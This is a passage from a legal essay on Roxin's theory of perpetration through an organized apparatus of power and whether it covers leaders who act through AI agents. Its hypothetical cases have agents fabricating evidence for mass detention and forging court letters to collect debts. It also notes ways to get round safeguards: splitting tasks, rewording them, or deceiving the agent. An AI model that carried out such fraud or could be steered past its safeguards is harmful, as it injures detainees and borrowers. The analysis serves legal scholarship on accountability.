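Otto's own solution is co-perpetration. Roxin had objected that the leader and the killer neither decide on the crime together nor carry it out together. Supporters reply that a member who joins such an organization tacitly agrees to its crimes, and that German courts already accept a major contribution at the planning stage as enough for co-perpetration. Meini answers that agreeing to belong to an organization is different from agreeing to a particular killing. The leader often does not know the victim, the time or the method, so there is little he and the killer could have decided together.

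This debate about freedom does not transfer easily to AI agents. The law does not hold an AI agent responsible, so it is not contradictory to say that a leader controls it. The critics therefore lose their best objection when nobody else is guilty. But the theory is then no longer needed for its original purpose, because Roxin devised it to explain how a leader could be a perpetrator behind a person who is also guilty.

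### Whether someone else would have fired

In the Katanga decision, the International Criminal Court's judges treated a large supply of subordinates as a guarantee that orders would be carried out, "if not by one subordinate, then by another" (quoted in Opinio Juris, *A New Approach to Criminal Responsibility*, 2021). Rotsch objects that a person must have control at the moment of the crime. Once a refugee had climbed over the Berlin Wall and reached the West, East Germany could not stop him however many guards it had in reserve. Even where a second attempt was possible, it would have happened at another time and place, and Rotsch regards it as a different act.

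Meini makes the same point with an assassin who changes his mind when he sees the victim. The organization can send a substitute, but it has to track the victim again, and by then the victim may be more careful. The substitute makes it likely that the organization will eventually succeed, but does not make this killing certain.

Ambos replied that it is enough for subordinates to be replaceable in general. He relies on the leaders' confidence that the apparatus will keep working and that someone will carry out the next order. Meini thinks Ambos is judging leaders by what they could do in the future, when the court has to judge them for a crime that has already happened.

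Replaceability could also clear the killer of responsibility, an objection Meini takes from the German professor Andreas Hoyer. If a court may hold someone responsible for a death only if he raised the risk of it, the man who fired is not responsible when a substitute was ready all along, because he did not raise the risk. Courts avoid this result by ignoring hypothetical substitutes when they judge the killer. Supporters of the theory therefore have to explain why the same substitutes should count against the leader.

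The condition is hardest to meet in secret groups. Their members often live together in hiding and have to trust one another, and some of their crimes need special skills, so few people can take over a job at short notice. Roxin conceded the point for a lone specialist, and the Peruvian judges in the Fujimori case stretched the condition to cover a trained unit. Orozco López doubts that Colombian courts have examined the condition at all. The FARC guerrillas and the paramilitaries who fought them were medium-sized organizations, scattered across the country in small units, and he finds it implausible that a unit's commander had substitutes readily available.

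Colombia's Supreme Court had treated guerrilla leaders as co-perpetrators before it adopted Roxin's approach to convict a former senator, Álvaro García, and a former intelligence chief, Jorge Noguera, in cases about politicians' links with the paramilitaries. Orozco López suspects the judges were more anxious to follow the international trend than persuaded by the theory.

Meini would drop the requirements of replaceability and detachment from the law, and ask instead whether the leader exploited his subordinates' readiness to carry out orders. This removes the need to guess about substitutes, but critics say it blurs the line between perpetrators and accessories. The restaurant owner also exploited his acquaintance's readiness to burn down a building. Meini can distinguish the two cases only by pointing to the leader's position in an organization that works by regular procedures, which brings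 back the question of what counts as such an organization.

Replacing the soldiers with AI agents would weaken Rotsch's objection but not remove it. If one agent refuses a job, a coordinating agent can pass it to another within seconds. But some opportunities come only once, as they did at the Wall, and a court would still have to decide whether the availability of a substitute that never acted can prove control.

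### Proving a structure instead of an act

Prosecutors normally have to connect the defendant's own conduct and state of mind with the crime, but under the theory of control they can spend much of a trial proving that a group had ranks, discipline and a shared plan. *Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert* (2012), written when the Court acquitted Ngudjolo, argues that the judges had shifted attention from the defendant's link with the crime to his link with the plan. If the plan is broad enough and need not itself be criminal, she warns, the Court comes close to punishing people for their role in a group.

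She would still let prosecutors use evidence about an organization. Strict discipline, and the defendant's part in maintaining it, may help show that he dominated the people who killed. But she calls these "elements of proof and not legal criteria", so a judge who finds a disciplined hierarchy must still decide whether the defendant dominated those particular killers.

The British judge Howard Morrison found examples of the problem in the Ntaganda case. In *Separate opinion of Judge Howard Morrison on Mr Ntaganda's appeal* (2021), he objects that the trial judges convicted Ntaganda as a perpetrator of murders and looting in Mongbwalu by Hema civilians who did not belong to his militia. The judges reasoned that armed militiamen were present and that the civilians followed the leaders' orders. However, they recorded in the same judgment that the killing and looting continued after the militia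 ordered a stop, and one witness called the civilians "very badly organised and disorderly". Morrison had no doubt that Ntaganda was guilty, but he could not see how the civilians' will had become irrelevant.

Morrison also questions whether Ntaganda controlled a second military operation, which Ntaganda's superior commanded. Morrison describes Ntaganda's contribution as fairly generic, mainly building up the militia and devising the tactics for an earlier attack. This example is weaker, because Morrison's footnotes record findings that Ntaganda attended two planning meetings for the operation, gave instructions and followed its progress by radio.

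The case against William Ruto, now Kenya's president, supports Morrison better. Prosecutors accused him of crimes during the violence that followed the 2007 election, and described a network of politicians, journalists, former police officers and soldiers, and elders from his Kalenjin community. Two of the three pre-trial judges accepted that this was a hierarchical apparatus of power. The third, Hans-Peter Kaul, called it "an amorphous alliance". In 2016 a majority of the trial judges ended the case after hearing the prosecution's evidence, because that evidence did not establish that the network existed.

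The collapse of that case is also the best reply to the objection, because prosecutors who relied on the structure of a group had to prove it, and they failed against Ruto and Katanga. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Adrian Fulford* (2012), written for the Lubanga judgment, the British judge even complained that the Court's test was too hard on prosecutors. It required a person who commits a crime jointly with others to have made an essential contribution to it. In a massacre with many participants, he thinks, judges can only guess what would have happened without one of them. Roxin himself had accepted that nobody can establish this afterwards, and required only a contribution of substantial importance.

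Morrison goes further and argues that in most organizations the leaders are as replaceable as the gunmen, so the organization would carry on if a leader refused on grounds of conscience. Roxin replies that a culprit is not excused just because someone else would have taken his place. Morrison accepts this, but he thinks it leaves the judges with little more than a rule that anyone who works effectively in a criminal chain of command is a perpetrator.

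Fulford finds the Court's test too strict, while Morrison finds it too flexible. Both complaints can be right, because judges can state a demanding rule and then accept weak evidence that it has been met. Ambos, one of the theory's main supporters, concedes that the word "organization" has no precise definition, and Orozco López adds that it is hard to say how many members a group needs to qualify as one.

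Using AI agents would not remove this vagueness. A court would have to decide whether one coordinating agent and five copies of it make an organization. Records of what the agents did could make the structure easy to prove, which would increase the risk that Van den Wyngaert describes. In Case B, prosecutors might show that every agent at the lender followed the coordinating agent's instructions and still have no evidence that the director wanted forged court orders.

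### A German theory at an international court

According to Just Security's *The ICC Ntaganda Appeals Judgment*, the most common complaint about the Court's approach is that the text of the Rome Statute does not support it. Fulford thinks the pre-trial judges adopted the theory because they wanted a clear line between committing a crime and ordering or assisting it. He reads the paragraphs of Article 25 as overlapping so that together they cover every eventuality. German courts need a sharp line because the range of sentences depends on it, whereas the Court's judges treat the degree of participation as one of many factors in sentencing.

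Van den Wyngaert relies on Article 22, which requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguities in the defendant's favour. The Statute covers crimes committed through another "person", and she finds no sign that the drafting states meant this to include an organization. They also left out planning and conspiracy, which would have suited masterminds. She doubts that anyone, in Congo or elsewhere, could have known that the article contained such an elaborate form of liability before the judges announced it. She refers to Thomas Weigend's 2011 article, subtitled "The Unexpected Career of a German Legal Concept", for criticism of Roxin's concept itself.

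Van den Wyngaert also rejects indirect co-perpetration. The pre-trial judges had read the "or" in "jointly with another or through another person" as allowing both at once. She replies that someone who says she will succeed as a doctor, a lawyer or a business executive plainly does not mean to be all three. She objects that a defendant could be held responsible for killers over whom he had no influence and with whom he shared no intention, but she does not object to combining forms of liability if prosecutors prove each in full. Morrison later called the theory an "invasive species" that had crowded out the other forms of liability in the Statute.

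The critics have good grounds for saying that the drafters did not write Roxin's conditions into the article. Their complaint about fair warning is weaker, since a commander who sends his men to kill villagers knows that this is a crime, whatever name the judges give to his part in it. Supporters can also point out that the Statute expressly allows a crime to be committed through a person who is criminally responsible. Judges have to decide when a leader does this and when he merely gives an order. Fulford would let committing and ordering overlap. Van den Wyngaert would require the leader to subjugate the will of the individual killer. This revives Otto's difficulty, because a killer whose will is subjugated hardly seems free. Roxin avoided that problem by basing the leader's control on the apparatus.

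The judges who reject the theory have remained a minority. Fulford still applied the Court's test to Lubanga, because the parties had prepared their cases on that basis, and Morrison, for a similar reason, voted to uphold Ntaganda's conviction. The argument from the text is stronger for AI agents, because a judge who will not read "person" to include an organization of people is unlikely to read it to include software.

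### What leaders would be convicted of instead

If the Court gave up the theory, prosecutors would mostly charge leaders with ordering or inducing crimes. Jolly (2015) reports that Lubanga's lawyers argued on appeal that masterminds belong under the paragraph on ordering or under superior responsibility, which punishes commanders for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Van den Wyngaert sees no danger that leaders would escape responsibility. Ordering may even be easier to prove, because prosecutors do not have to show near-automatic obedience.

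She also denies that an accessory is necessarily less guilty than a perpetrator. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted two Germans as accessories for supplying the poison gas used in the death camps, and sentenced them to death. The Special Court for Sierra Leone gave Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, fifty years for aiding and abetting crimes in Sierra Leone. That example is less clear than she suggests, because the judges also convicted Taylor of planning some of the attacks.

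National cases support the same conclusion. The life sentences in the Argentine junta case stood even though the theory was rejected. In the German border case, only Albrecht, whom the lower court had treated as an aider, received a longer sentence on appeal.

The choice can matter more in some cases. Some offences require the perpetrator to hold a certain position, such as a public office. Meini points out that if a subordinate without that position carries out the act, he does not commit the offence, so his superior cannot be an accessory to it. The choice may also have mattered in Katanga's trial. According to Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice, an advocacy group, the judges convicted him as an accessory to killings, attacks on civilians, pillaging and the destruction of property, but acquitted him as an accessory to rape and sexual slavery. They were not satisfied that those two crimes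 had been part of the attackers' common purpose. It is uncertain whether he would have been convicted of them as a perpetrator, since prosecutors would still have had to prove what he knew.

*Indirect Perpetration Theory* (Granik, 2015) defends the theory against the American professor Jens Ohlin, who wanted to replace it, along with joint criminal enterprise, with a form of collective liability for people who share an intention. Granik thinks the label itself is a good reason to keep the theory, because saying that a leader committed murder through his subordinates is more accurate than saying he shared collective liability. Granik argues that international trials probably do little to deter heads of state, but that they express condemnation and give victims some sense of justice, so the Court should describe accurately what a leader did.

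Van den Wyngaert agrees that labels should be fair, but she does not regard "ordered the murders" as a lesser label. In *Reflections on Indirect (Co-)Perpetration through an Organization*, Orozco López and Silva Santaularia (2022) argue that neither Roxin's theory nor the Court's version captures that the leader is more responsible than the people who carry out his orders. Both theories call the leader and the gunman perpetrators, which puts them on the same level.

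Instead of both theories, they outline a system that classifies participants by their type of influence over the crime. Meini describes a related proposal by the Swiss professor Hans Vest, who distinguishes leadership, organization and execution. Such a scheme would fit a large hierarchy better than a choice between perpetrator and accessory. But courts could not simply adopt it where a statute requires that choice. Judges would also have to decide how much influence puts someone in each category, and that standard could prove as vague as the test of control.

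All the critics' alternatives require a human subordinate who has committed a crime. In Case A, the agents that fabricated the evidence cannot commit crimes, and the police officers who make the arrests may believe the files are genuine. Van den Wyngaert argues that prosecutors can convict a general without Roxin's theory, because the soldiers' guilt makes him an accessory. Her argument does not extend to the minister, whom prosecutors would have to convict as a perpetrator of some kind.

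## The view that control over an organization extends to AI agents

Roxin's theory offers one way to treat the minister in Case A as a perpetrator. The AI agents take the place of the guards and clerks in his examples, and the minister commits the crimes through the department, much as a camp commandant commits murder through the camp. Two arguments support this extension, one about how sure a leader can be that an order will succeed, and the other about what label a court should use when it convicts someone who organizes wrongdoing on a large scale.

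### A more reliable staff

Roxin based the leader's control on near-certainty about the result, and none of his four conditions requires the person who carries out the order to be guilty. If a leader can commit murder through people who might have refused, it should be easier to show that a leader can commit a crime through AI agents that no court would hold responsible.

A fleet of agents may also give a leader more assurance than a human staff that orders will be carried out. An army has to find a replacement for a soldier who refuses, and that soldier may meanwhile warn the victims or talk to a journalist. If an agent refuses, a coordinating agent can start a new copy of the same model within seconds, with the same instructions and access to records. A government that plans a mass crime normally needs many people to cooperate, any of whom may leak the plan or delay it, but the minister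 in Case A needs only a few technicians.

The comparison has a weakness because the agents are copies. If ten soldiers would each refuse an order half the time, and each decides independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand. Ten copies of one model have had the same training, so if the first will not invent a witness statement, the other nine probably will not either. Their answers vary a little from one attempt to the next, but the chance that all ten refuse could be far closer to one half than to one in a thousand. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta 2024) cites a similar warning by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that a software flaw in one weapon system is likely to exist in every identical system.

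Having many agents therefore does not by itself make them replaceable in Roxin's sense. The minister gains more assurance that the task will be done from being able to reword it, divide it into pieces that look harmless, or switch to a model with fewer restrictions. Tests of the agents would have to show how far this works in practice.

Another difficulty is that the argument from assured execution is strongest when the crime is part of the order and weakens as the order becomes vaguer. Roxin's leader may leave the method open, as Pinochet said he did with his secret police chief, but is sure that a crime will happen because the order calls for one. A leader who gives agents a lawful goal and lets them choose the means can be sure only that they will pursue the goal.

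### What to call the leader

Fair labelling is the principle that a conviction should accurately describe what the person did. Granik used it to defend applying the theory to heads of state, and Van den Wyngaert replied that "ordered the murders" is no lesser label. She assumed that the subordinates were human. If a leader who works only through AI agents is not a perpetrator, the only labels left are for carelessness and poor supervision, which would badly misdescribe a minister who ordered thousands of forged files.

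García Alfaraz (2025), a criminal lawyer at the University of Salamanca, gives a reason to expect that leaders would seek the milder labels. Her *El uso de las armas autónomas* is about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, most of which belong to the most powerful states. She expects these states to blame unlawful killings on technical faults, and sees this as part of a wider pattern in which international criminal law punishes the weak and spares the powerful.

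This view and the simpler one, that the minister used a tool, both make the minister a perpetrator, so fair labelling does not help a court choose between them. Supporters of Roxin's theory can say only that "through the department" better describes how the minister worked than "with a computer" does.

### One agent or a whole apparatus

Lawyers who want to extend indirect perpetration to AI rely on two ideas. The more common one treats the AI system as an innocent agent, like the airport porter. It requires neither an organization nor replaceable members, so it could apply to a single system. The obstacle is statutes that require the crime to be committed through "another person", which many lawyers read as a human being.

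Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, proposed a version of this view in 2010. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, credits Gaeta with a similar proposal, under which autonomous weapons are "unwitting intermediaries" and a human is liable if they had enough control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely outcome. In a 2024 article, however, Gaeta argues that whoever uses such a weapon in an attack performs the act of directing the attack, even though an algorithm picks the target. On that account the user is a direct perpetrator and the weapon is not an intermediary.

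The other idea actually extends Roxin's theory by treating the whole fleet as the apparatus, including the coordinating agent, the agents under it and the officials who keep them running. Few authors defend it. García Alfaraz comes closest, with what she calls indirect perpetration through control of the technological organization.

She begins with two objections to treating an autonomous weapon as an instrument in Roxin's sense. The weapon is not passive, and its behaviour comes from internal processes that neither the programmer nor the operator determines or can inspect. She responds by changing the requirement so that the leader need only control the structure that deploys and supervises the system, including the system's design and the handling of its risks, even if nobody can predict each decision.

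García Alfaraz's version deals with unpredictability, but it gives up much of what Roxin wanted to explain, which was why a leader counts as having committed particular murders. She writes that it aims to prevent risks and does not seek to attribute a specific result. She connects it with the collective responsibility of institutions and with compliance programmes, the internal rules and checks that organizations use to try to stay within the law.

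Her test of control does not distinguish between two of her own examples. In one, a commander sends a drone into a crowded area, knowing that its targeting is wrong 30 per cent of the time, especially in telling civilians from fighters. In the other, a commander switches on a gun turret at a border without checking its settings, which treat any metal object as a weapon, and it fires on refugees carrying pots and cutlery. Both commanders had control over the structure and handled its risks badly. She would convict the first of an intentional crime and the second of negligence, and that difference depends entirely on what they knew.

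A defender of Roxin's theory need not accept her looser idea of control, which she adopted to deal with weapons that hit the wrong people. The original idea of near-certainty already fits agents that do what the leader told them to do.

### Persons, things and "actants"

Criminal law distinguishes persons, who can commit crimes, from things, which persons use. In *Sobre una adecuación del derecho penal ante los conflictos*, Navarro-Dolmestch (2025), a Chilean professor of criminal law, argues that AI systems fit neither group and proposes a third category between them, the "actant" (*actuante*). An actant chooses its own actions to achieve a purpose that a human designer has set. It has some autonomy and can adapt and interact with its surroundings, and people may be unable to predict or explain what it does.

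He stops short of treating such systems as persons, because he thinks punishing machines would degrade the human dignity on which criminal law rests. To show why the category of things is too narrow, he imagines a man holding an intelligent gun that decides for itself when to fire, and asks which of them killed the victim.

Navarro-Dolmestch raises the legal consequences only for discussion. Lawyers might extend indirect perpetration to cases in which the intermediary is a machine, and might extend accessory liability so that a person could take part in an act that "belongs" to an actant. Navarro-Dolmestch's *Inteligencia artificial como «actuante» en el derecho penal* (2025) is firmer on indirect perpetration, and favours convicting people on that basis when they use an AI system's capabilities.

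His definition leaves out the clearest cases, however. If someone gives the system an unlawful purpose, he classes it as a mere object, like a dog that its owner has trained to attack anyone it meets. The minister's agents in Case A would therefore not be actants. This makes it hard to say who could commit a crime *through* an actant. Users with a criminal purpose turn the system into an object, and other users usually lack the intent that indirect perpetration requires. That seems to leave mainly leaders who set a lawful goal and accept that the agents may break the law to reach it.

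Ramos-Zaga (2025), in *Reconstrucción dogmática del sujeto penal ante los sistemas autónomos de inteligencia artificial*, develops the idea into something closer to a legal test. Ramos-Zaga, a Peruvian scholar, combines Navarro-Dolmestch's category with the work of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who counted things as well as people among the participants, or actants, in an event. Under what Ramos-Zaga calls technological indirect perpetration, a person commits a crime through an actant by having "functional control" over it, meaning the ability to determine its behaviour sufficiently by setting its parameters, choosing its training data or restricting what it may do. The person need not control every action, but must have determined the type of behaviour in the setting where the system actually operated.

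Where functional control is missing, he would instead base responsibility on negligence in configuring the system or breach of a duty to supervise it. He uses the actant as a reference point to help a court sort the contributions of designers, operators and users. He would not hold these people responsible if several systems interact and cause harm of a different kind from the risk any of them created. He accepts that some gaps in responsibility will remain, and suggests that they may justify banning such systems where humans cannot control the danger, or leaving compensation to civil law.

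The word "actant" usually adds little to "tool". A man who deliberately uses the intelligent gun to kill his enemy has killed with a tool. If he was only carrying the gun and it went off, the court has to ask whether he was careless. Navarro-Dolmestch himself quotes the criminal lawyer Mark Dsouza's point that an unpredictable tool is still a tool. Ramos-Zaga's questions about parameters and restrictions are useful, but a court could also ask them about a tool.

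The category would change the law on accessory liability. At present, nobody can aid a crime that no human has committed. Suppose the company hosting the lender's agents in Case B learns from a borrower's complaint that the agents are forging court letters, but keeps hosting them. If clerks had forged the letters, prosecutors could consider charging the hosting company's managers with aiding fraud. If the agents forged them and the director knew nothing, no human has committed a fraud for the managers to aid. Under Navarro-Dolmestch's suggestion, the managers could be accessories to an act of the agents.

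This would not make everyone who supplies infrastructure liable, because aiding still requires knowledge, and a host who knew nothing would not be an accessory. But accessory liability normally also requires that the main perpetrator be guilty, or at least have acted with intent. That requirement would disappear, and Navarro-Dolmestch offers nothing to replace it.

Ramos-Zaga's test also risks extending liability to developers. They choose training data and set most of the restrictions on a model, while the minister in Case A has probably done neither. Read literally, the test makes the developer of a general-purpose model a likelier perpetrator than the leader who gave the order. The test's reference to the setting in which the system operated narrows this, as does the need for intent. Ramos-Zaga's duty to supervise is broader still, since it can fall on anyone who brings a source of danger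 into circulation, which might include every company that supplies models. This would matter little for ordinary fraud, which the law does not punish when it is merely negligent, but it could matter a great deal when people die.

### The minister's case, condition by condition

The crime in Case A is the unlawful detention of thousands of people, and the fabricated files are the means.

Command is the easiest condition to satisfy. The minister heads the department and used that authority to order the fabrication. The coordinating agent has roughly the role of the camp commandant in Roxin's hierarchy, passing orders down and adding details of its own. No court can convict the agent as it could the commandant, which removes a layer of responsibility but doesn't change the minister's own position. A technician who gave the agents access to the detention system, knowing what it was for, would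 be an aider.

The minister's command may be less secure if an outside company runs the model on its own servers and can stop the agents by cutting off the service. But the company could not order anyone's detention, and Roxin's condition is about authority to give orders.

The agents writing the files are replaceable in the ordinary case, because the coordinating agent can give an unfinished file to another agent, and a few failures would not save the minority from detention. Rotsch's objection about the refugee who has already crossed the Wall is much weaker here, because the exact moment at which an agent writes a file does not matter. A refusal by every copy of the model, or by the coordinating agent, would be more serious, because the minister's staff would have to change the instructions or install another model.

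Under Roxin's own limit on the theory, an organization that orders forged passports from an independent workshop only instigates the forgery. Agents that a ministry rents are more like its own clerks than like that workshop, even though an outside company supplies them. The workshop's owner decides whether to take the job, while a company that supplies a model usually makes no decision about a particular file, though its safeguards may block some files.

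The department is also detached from the law in Roxin's sense, because fabricating evidence is part of its regular work, even if it also does lawful work. A licensed company would be a much harder case.

Readiness to act is the condition that fits AI agents worst, because they have none of the ambitions and fears that Roxin had in mind. Since the condition is meant to raise the chance that an order succeeds, a court could instead ask how reliably the agents follow instructions. This is a bigger change than it may seem, because the pressures on Roxin's subordinates came largely from their organization, whereas the developer trained the agents to follow instructions, perhaps with safeguards that the minister has had to remove. The German Federal Court of Justice, however, required only that the leader exploit the subordinates' readiness, which the minister plainly does.

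If a court accepts this reading and accepts that an apparatus can consist mostly of software, the minister has committed the detentions through the department. The minister clearly knew about the fabrication, because the order included it.

The prosecution may not need this view. The police officers who make the arrests are human, and if they believe the files, they are ordinary innocent agents. If they know the files are false, they are guilty themselves, and Roxin's theory applies to them in its original form. The case depends on the AI agents alone only where a detention takes effect without any human act, for example if the system automatically extends a prisoner's custody.

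The theory is most useful in Case A because a real department would contain a mixture of all these. Some officers would believe the files, some would suspect and say nothing, and some steps would involve no officer at all. Prosecutors who had to choose a form of liability for each arrest might need thousands of findings about who knew what. If the department as a whole is the minister's instrument, they can instead prove one order and one apparatus. Van den Wyngaert's warning about proving a structure in place of an act still applies, but less strongly when the leader expressly ordered the fabrication.

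### Verdicts on the lender and the software company

In Case B, the director commands agents that can replace one another, but the order set a collection target and did not call for a crime. Under Roxin's own theory, the director is not a perpetrator through an organization, both because the lender is a lawful business and because the director was sure only that the agents would collect money. Without the condition of detachment from the law, the director could be a perpetrator if the prosecution proved that the director knew the agents would deceive borrowers and accepted it. Under García Alfaraz's version, the missing checks might be enough for control, but a fraud conviction would still require intent.

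Case C falls outside the theory. The engineers neither ordered nor wanted a break-in to anyone's real systems. Ramos-Zaga would ask whether they configured the test negligently. That seems likely, but breaking into a computer system is normally a crime only when done on purpose.

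## The view that AI agents are tools and their user commits the crime directly

On a simpler view, AI agents are tools, and the minister in Case A, who uses them to lock people up, commits the crime directly, like a forger with a printing press. A prosecutor may then not need a theory of organizations to convict the minister. Coco reports that lawyers widely regard AI as a tool, and that the law of war treats even the most advanced autonomous weapon as a means of warfare. Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of Quarck's book on intelligent agents, adds that most Germans who have written books on the subject reject holding the AI itself criminally responsible, under present law or a reformed one.

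### Using an instrument and using a person

Coco argues that a human who commits a crime using an AI system is a direct perpetrator, because the system "is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." Several authors, including Ohlin, think instead that indirect perpetration suits crimes committed with AI. Coco grants that an autonomous weapon might seem to fit Article 25 of the Rome Statute, under which the person used need not be criminally responsible, but he objects that an AI system is not a person, or at least not yet.

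The rest of the article supports him. Its text, set out in Ambos's *Article 25 Individual criminal responsibility*, first gives the Court jurisdiction over "natural persons" and then makes "a person who commits a crime" liable to punishment. It would be odd if "person" included software a few lines later.

Coco gives the example of a government cyberwarfare specialist who secretly corrupts the data an enemy's targeting system learns from, so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's forces deploy the system without knowing this, and it strikes civilians. Coco compares the specialist to someone who pulls a trigger, provided that corrupting the data counts as an attack. The example is less clear than he suggests, because the specialist also deceived the enemy officers who deployed the system. A court could therefore call the specialist an indirect perpetrator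 through those officers without deciding anything about AI. Coco notes that the international lawyer Marco Sassòli classes such a case as indirect perpetration.

Kızılırmak finds an inconsistency among writers who treat AI as an innocent agent. Some do so only for simple systems, because the user controls these completely, while others do so only for highly autonomous ones, because these resemble a child who acts without understanding. But a system that the user controls completely is a tool like a firearm, and a person who shoots someone is not said to kill through an innocent agent. For an autonomous system, the user would have to dominate the system's will, and Kızılırmak does not think that present systems have one.

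The person who uses the tool need not be the one who switches it on. Kızılırmak imagines programmers who leave pavements out of a self-driving car's training data so that it will hit pedestrians, and he would convict them as direct perpetrators.

### "Through another" in the German code

In *„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme*, Teichmann (2026) argues in detail for the tool view under German law. Teichmann writes mainly about botnets, which are networks of computers that an attacker has infected and controls remotely. The attacker can make thousands of machines flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Because the machines do this while the attacker is elsewhere, he can seem to act through them.

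Teichmann replies that someone who operates a machine by remote control still acts himself, however far away he is. The code has a separate category for acting "through another" because in those cases a human being stands between the perpetrator and the crime. The Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht's *Übersicht*, a German teaching summary, likewise calls the intermediary a "human tool". A bot cannot have the kind of defect that makes a porter or a child an innocent agent, because the law places no duties on it.

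Teichmann also argues from the German constitution. Article 103 allows the state to punish an act only if a statute made it punishable beforehand. Courts may interpret the words of a criminal statute, but they may not extend them by analogy to cases they do not cover if this would harm the defendant. Teichmann thinks that reading "another" to include a machine would be such an analogy. Navarro-Dolmestch wants to extend indirect perpetration to "actants", which would meet the same obstacle in Germany.

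The ban on analogy would rarely prevent the attacker's conviction, because a court can treat them as a direct perpetrator of the same offence. Teichmann is more worried about people with peripheral roles. If software could be an intermediary, a court might easily call anyone who supplied the infrastructure or wrote the malware an indirect perpetrator. He wants courts to ask instead how closely that person was involved in the plan, how much they controlled and what they intended.

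American prosecutors may not face this dispute. Kızılırmak treats the federal provision on wilfully causing an offence as equivalent to the German rule, but the federal provision's phrase "causes an act to be done" does not clearly require a human intermediary.

Coco calls the choice between direct and indirect perpetration "not particularly consequential", because the human is a perpetrator either way. He is right about completed crimes, but the label can matter if the police intervene early. Suppose they arrest the minister an hour after the order, before any agent has written a file. If the agents were intermediaries, a German court might say that the attempt began when the minister released them to do their work, which is one of the views lawyers discuss for human intermediaries. For software, Teichmann would place the start later, at the step that leads directly to the harm. On his approach,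 the minister may not yet have attempted anything.

### Teichmann's test questions

Teichmann proposes a sequence of questions for courts dealing with automated crimes:

1. Did a human intermediary do something that is relevant to the offence? If so, the person behind may be an indirect perpetrator or an accessory.
2. If no human did, who set off the process by technical means? That person is normally a direct perpetrator using a tool.
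3. Was there an organization of replaceable people who shared out the work, and did it produce the crime almost automatically although its members were fully responsible? Only then should a court consider control over an organization, and Teichmann has reservations even there.
4. Did the process have effects that the perpetrator did not control? The court should ask whether they still count as the perpetrator's work and whether the perpetrator intended them. It should not change the form of perpetration to solve this problem.

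The last question depends on the German doctrine of objective attribution, under which a result counts as someone's work only if that person created a risk that the law disapproves of and this risk came true. The doctrine is useful for computer crime because a worm may spread faster than its author planned, or a flood of traffic aimed at one company may also bring down another.

In ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, one group may write the program and hold the keys while "affiliates" carry out the attacks. The affiliates are people and can replace one another, so a court might consider applying Roxin's theory to their relationship with the group. Teichmann warns, however, that many such arrangements look more like a market in which criminals buy standard services from one another. In any case, the program that locks the files is a tool of whoever launches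 it. In his view, a program's regular operation does not make it an organization in the sense of the German judgments, and a court that treated it as one would empty an already disputed theory of its content.

### Agents that choose their own means

A botnet does what the attacker's command specifies, whereas an AI agent given a goal may find a method that nobody suggested. Teichmann briefly considers attack programs that pick their own targets. He thinks that the more a system adapts, the less it helps to describe it as a person, and that the difficult questions will then concern intent and objective attribution. He developed his reasons with botnets and scripts in mind, so some of them may not hold for AI agents.

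The argument from the wording does hold. If "another" means a human being, the word excludes an agent that plans for weeks just as it excludes a script.

Teichmann's claim that a bot carries out commands but does not decide anything is harder to apply to AI agents. The agents in Case B chose forged court orders from many possible ways to collect a debt. He also writes that software cannot be mistaken, but an agent can act on false information, as the one in Case C did when its engineers told it that it was in a simulation. A user might even deceive an agent to get around its safeguards, which looks much like deceiving the porter at the airport. But the porter's mistake matters in law because without it he would be a thief. An agent would not be guilty even if it had all the facts, so deceiving it is legally closer to picking a lock.

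Teichmann's objection does not depend on how simple the software is, so it also applies to a fleet of agents. A fleet resembles an organization much more than a botnet does, since its agents divide up the work and can take over one another's jobs. But German judges used the idea of an organization to explain how a leader can control a crime that fully responsible people carry out, and a fleet contains no such people. That gives Teichmann a good reason to call the theory unnecessary here, though it does not make it incoherent to describe a fleet in Roxin's terms.

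### Whose act an autonomous strike is

Gaeta writes that even machines that select their own targets are only "tools" of the user. She treats the strike as the user's act even when the weapon hits something its operator did not mean to hit, which the American military calls an unintended engagement.

Gaeta's argument starts from the definition of the war crime of attacking civilians, which consists of an act (directing an attack) and a circumstance (the target is civilian). An officer whose missile goes astray because of a fault has still launched an attack, and she thinks the same is true when an algorithm picks the target. The fault may explain why the attack hit civilians, and it bears on what the officer knew and intended, but the officer still committed the act.

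Gaeta disputes a version of the common view that a machine's autonomy weakens the link between the human and the harm. Her argument concerns the responsibility of states. Boutin accepts that the decision to deploy a partly autonomous weapon links a state to its strikes, but finds the link too weak if nobody can intervene after launch. Gaeta sees no reason why the same decision should be enough in one case and not in the other. Her reply carries over to criminal law only in part, because she also argues that attributing an act to a state does not depend on causation, whereas a conviction for murder does.

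Gaeta's conclusion also depends heavily on how the Rome Statute defines these attacks. The crime of attacking civilians does not require that anyone die, so launching the attack completes the act. Murder, unlawful detention and fraud, however, require harm to a victim. For those crimes, her reasoning supports the view that the agent did not act in the user's place, but a prosecutor must still show that the user's instruction caused the harm.

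Criminal courts have dealt with automated systems mainly where a human was supposed to be watching. Gaeta cites a 2019 crash near Los Angeles in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people. A court convicted the driver, and Gaeta thinks the automation made no difference because the driver had to stay alert. A manager who leaves agents to work alone for weeks has no comparable role when the harm occurs.

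### The obstacle that Roxin had to remove

Roxin's theory makes an exception to the responsibility principle for leaders who act through free and guilty subordinates. If the minister's detention system consists entirely of software, there are no such subordinates, so the principle does not apply and no exception is needed. A court can rely on the ordinary rule that people answer for what they do with their instruments.

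Roxin's theory and the tool view each give a positive reason for calling someone a perpetrator. Roxin's theory relies on the near-certainty that a distant leader's order will succeed, while the tool view relies on the user having deliberately started the process that produced the result. Courts convict bombers on the second basis without asking whether a spare bomb was available. Even if a bomb had only a one in three chance of exploding, a bomber who wanted the victim dead has committed murder if it kills them. The likelihood that ten copies of a model would all refuse the same order is a problem for Roxin's idea of replaceability, but it does not matter to the tool view so long as one of them carried out the order.

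### People between the leader and the agents

The tool view works best when one human gives the instructions. In a real ministry, the minister would probably speak to a manager, and the manager would write the instructions for the agents. The manager is then the user in the ordinary sense, and it is unclear whether the minister also commits the crime directly.

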